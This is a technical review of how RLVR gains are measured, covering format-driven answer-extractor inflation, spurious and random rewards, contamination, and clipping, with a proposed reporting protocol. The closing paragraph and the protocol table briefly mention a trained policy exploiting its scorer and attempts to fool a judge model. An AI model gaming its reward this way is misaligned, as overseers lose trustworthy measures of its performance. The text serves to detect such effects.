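*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain comes from where a model writes its answer. Lyu took pairs of released models, each a base model and the model RLVR produced from it, generated their responses once and scored the same responses with two answer extractors. The first was a harness extractor, copied from public evaluation or training code. The second was a fixed extractor that Lyu wrote to read an explicitly stated answer in either a box or plain text.

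Write B for the base model's accuracy and T for the trained model's, with a subscript h when the harness extractor reads the answers and f when the fixed one does. The reported gain and the fixed-extractor gain are then

$$g_{\text{rep}} = T_h - B_h, \qquad g_{\text{fix}} = T_f - B_f$$

The format gain D is the part of the reported gain that the fixed extractor doesn't find, and the format share is its fraction of the reported gain:

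$$D = g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

Rearranging the terms shows where a format gain comes from:

$$D = \big[B_f - B_h\big]-\big[T_f - T_h\big]$$

Each bracket is the credit that the harness extractor misses for one of the models. If it misses 10 points for both, both scores are too low but the gain is right. If it misses 25 points for the base model and 5 for the trained one, the measured gain is 20 points too high. An extractor's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how much it distorts a comparison.

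In one of Lyu's examples, a science question from the ARC-Challenge test asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, states in plain text that option B is correct. The trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the trained model. The next table shows the gain that each extractor measured on the same responses to 500 ARC-Challenge questions.

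| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Of the 30.6-point gain measured by the box-only extractors, 20.8 points (68%) are format gain. The remaining 9.8 points still overstate the improvement, because the fixed extractor counts a missing answer as wrong, and it found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the chosen option was written out on its own line. Language models that graded the responses to a sample of 80 questions found both models 90% accurate. On this test, RLVR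 may have improved the answers very little or not at all.

### The result for four 7B pairs

Lyu's main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, three from Zeng and colleagues' SimpleRL-Zoo and the fourth from an earlier release by the same group. Lyu tested them on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics the models had trained on. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons in which scores from the harness extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could find an answer in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both models.

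The reported gain averaged 22.5 points, but the gain measured with the fixed extractor averaged only 4.0. The difference is the format gain, which makes up 82% of the total reported gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers this share to 75%.

The main cause is that the trained models box more of their answers. Among the out-of-domain responses that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. The habit of boxing mathematical answers had apparently carried over to multiple-choice questions. Asking for a box in the prompt lowered the format share only from 86% to 79%.

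The fixed extractor could be biased, so Lyu also had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third settling disagreements. None of the three was given the correct answer or the identity of the model that wrote the response. Their readings put the format share at 77%, compared with 82% using the fixed extractor. They matched the extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found an answer. They also found answers it had missed, and these were more often correct for the trained models, which explains the lower figure. The sample is too small to show whether the two percentages differ, and no person checked the readings.

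#### Where the format share is smaller

The 82% depends heavily on using extractors that look in the box first. Lyu applied them to these three tests, although the repositories they come from mostly don't. The two box-only extractors gave format shares of 85% and 83%, while the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, gave 56%. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper used a script based on the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, but with a different prompt and random sampling, so Lyu's result doesn't show how much of that paper's gains came from format. The same problem could still affect published results. Lyu surveyed 18 releases and found 17 sets of out-of-domain multiple-choice results. At least 13 of these came from reading answers out of generated text.

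On math problems with free-form answers, the base and trained models both boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read, so the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

Format also accounted for almost none of the measured gain on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, where its share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). When the prompt asked for a box, the base model used one in 99.2% of its responses, so the extractor had few unboxed answers to miss. But seven of the nine comparisons used a prompt that didn't ask for a box, and there the MATH extractor could read at most 3% of the base model's answers and 19% of the trained model's. The gains it measured from those few answers were about the right size, but this was partly a coincidence. This pair of models also differs from the others in training recipe and developer, so it can't show that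 the format gain disappears with scale.

A fixed extractor can fail too. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy measured with Lyu's extractor fell 19 points after RLVR because the trained model stated its answers in forms the extractor couldn't read. Among the responses it could read, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.5%.

### Rewards that carry little or no information

Training can also improve a model's answers without giving it any information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

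| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
| One example | The correct answer to a single training problem | +26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any box that isn't empty | +13.8 |

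Random rewards give the most surprising result. A coin flip accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so J is zero and the average update should have no consistent direction. This holds even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, because most of the discouraged ones are then correct too.

The format reward, which doesn't check answers, produced about half the gain of the ground-truth reward. Some of this gain is again the extractor effect, but rewarding boxed answers also changed how the model reasoned.

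The one-example experiment follows Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025), who found that training on a single problem can match training on thousands. They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that a small amount of data is enough to bring it out. This seems right, but the example may teach the model less mathematics than the result suggests. Lyu notes that a reward for format alone recovers most of the gain in this setting.

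Few of these results held for other model families. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. Training on one example also often failed outside the Qwen family.

#### A low starting score

Part of the gain comes from measuring the untrained model with a poorly suited prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and found that much of the apparent improvement only raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already had without a chat template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

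In an essay on seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that most of the papers reported lower scores for their base models than the official ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what the base model achieves with a few worked examples in the prompt, which are easy to add.

### Three explanations for the random-reward gain

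The starting score can't explain why rewards assigned by coin flip would improve the policy's responses. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Without clipping | On new problems | Which models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | The steady gain disappears | It remains if the same habits help | Those with a common, useful habit |
| Contamination | No clear prediction | It disappears | Those that memorized the test |
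| Model strength | It can remain | It remains if the model does well on them | Those that already answer mostly correctly |

#### Clipping

GRPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, above its value when the policy generated the response. The limit is 0.024 for a token that started at 0.02, but 1.02 for a token that started at 0.85, which is higher than any probability can go. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off upward pushes only for the less likely tokens, so the policy should drift toward what it already does most often.

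Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python, and these were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, over 90% contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of response stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 95% would add about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough, because the problems the model originally answered without code may be harder.

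Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, but in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, accepting every response with that word destroyed two other models' arithmetic. The difference fits the idea of conditional advantage, since code went with better answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models and worse answers in the other two.

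Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses that matched an incorrect label and contained no Python, the MATH-500 gain was just as large.

To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues turned it off in three ways, and none of these runs reproduced the steady improvement over 650 steps. Some runs with other random seeds did improve, apparently by chance. The first version of their paper didn't settle what caused the gain, but in the February 2026 revision they attribute it to clipping and warn that it doesn't reflect a real improvement in capability.

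Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Runs without clipping often improved, while clipping could cause a decline. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, which affected no more than 0.2% of tokens.

This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs. It compares the typical sizes of the two terms, but under random rewards the larger one averages out, so a small but consistent bias could still matter over hundreds of updates. The runs without clipping show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain. The large variation between runs may explain why the two teams reached different conclusions.

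#### Contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* presents strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

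The researchers then built RandomCalculation, a test the model couldn't have seen, by generating arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed its best of 16 attempts before training. With random rewards, training was unstable. It produced small gains on 5-step problems, which the paper attributes to format, and these faded on 10-step problems.

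This fits the contamination explanation but doesn't fully establish it. Long expressions with decimal answers differ from MATH-500 problems in kind as well as age, and the habits that help on word problems may not help with them. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, so it was more informative than an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because fewer wrong responses can earn a reward by chance. For a group of G responses with n correct ones, they measure how far the correct responses' total reward rises above the level expected from the group's mean. Replacing a perfect scorer with coin flips reduces this quantity by an average of

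$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct, but only 1.75 when 14 or 2 are correct. This loss equals the entire signal a perfect scorer would have given, so on average nothing remains to improve the policy. The formula helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they get better.

The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't show comparable gains, although it may also have been contaminated. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

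These results show that the effect isn't specific to Qwen, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues say that both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama showed signs of it on MATH-500. Responses were also limited to 8,192 tokens, which models of this kind often exceed, so learning to finish within the limit could explain part of the gain.

#### New evidence from OLMo

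Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data. They trained both versions on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of responses.

| Source of the responses | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
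|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining version | Pretraining version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training version | Pretraining version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Memorized test problems can't easily explain gains on synthetic ones. The two versions received identical responses and rewards, so the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance can't explain the difference between them. Something about the model being trained must also matter. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model acquires the relevant knowledge late in pretraining, and that once it enters mid-training, further training can help it use that knowledge even when the reward doesn't identify correct answers.

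Another test replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose in some runs, from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction also specifies the format of the final answer, so better formatting may account for some of this gain.

The best runs also make the effect of random rewards look more dependable than it is. The average gain of 4.5 points is much less striking than the best result of 80%. Finding the best runs requires checking accuracy afterward, which uses information that random rewards don't contain.

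No single explanation fits all of this evidence. Contamination probably contributed to the gains on MATH-500, and findings about clipping still conflict. Across the experiments, training can bring out abilities a model already has, even when the reward doesn't identify correct answers.

### Checks that separate the causes

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They therefore consider many results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 open to doubt, and they propose a reporting protocol to make future studies easier to interpret.

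| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scorer | Its version and settings, with the evaluation scorer described separately |
| Scorer errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and attempts to fool any model used as a judge |
| Training | Oracle reward beside training reward, final and best checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@k, and variation between runs |
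| Evaluation | Several model families, random-reward and format-reward baselines, tests newer than the model, a contamination check, and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward agrees with the correct answers |
| Data | Checked reference answers, distillation data filtered by true correctness, and released verdicts and code |

The easiest check is to rescore the stored responses with a second extractor. If the gain shrinks when the same extractor is used for both models, the lost part came from format. Lyu also recommends naming the extractor behind every score and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses. A low rate is a warning sign even before training starts. Missing answers should count as wrong for both models, since excluding them could raise a model's score by leaving out hard questions.

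Format-only and random-reward baselines require extra training runs, but they show how much rewarding correct answers added. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the ground-truth reward beat the format reward by 15.3 points and random rewards by only 7.7. These differences don't divide the gain into exact parts, because different rewards can produce the same habit. But a new reward that adds 20 points on this model may be no better than a random one. Random-reward results vary so much that a single run is a poor baseline.

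Testing several model families shows whether a gain depends on one model's habits or memorized data. The families should differ in their pretraining data, since models from the same family tend to respond alike.

Newer tests help separate memorization from ability. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with ground-truth rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME 2025 is very short, so a larger new test would be more convincing. Another useful check is to give the model part of a problem, because a model that can complete the question has probably seen it before.

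Reporting the oracle reward alongside the training reward can expose a policy that exploits its scorer, as it did for the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues tested. But if the oracle uses the same answer extractor as the training scorer, both rewards can rise just because the policy learns to put its answers in a box. The oracle should therefore recognize a correct answer anywhere in the response, even if the training scorer deliberately accepts only one format.
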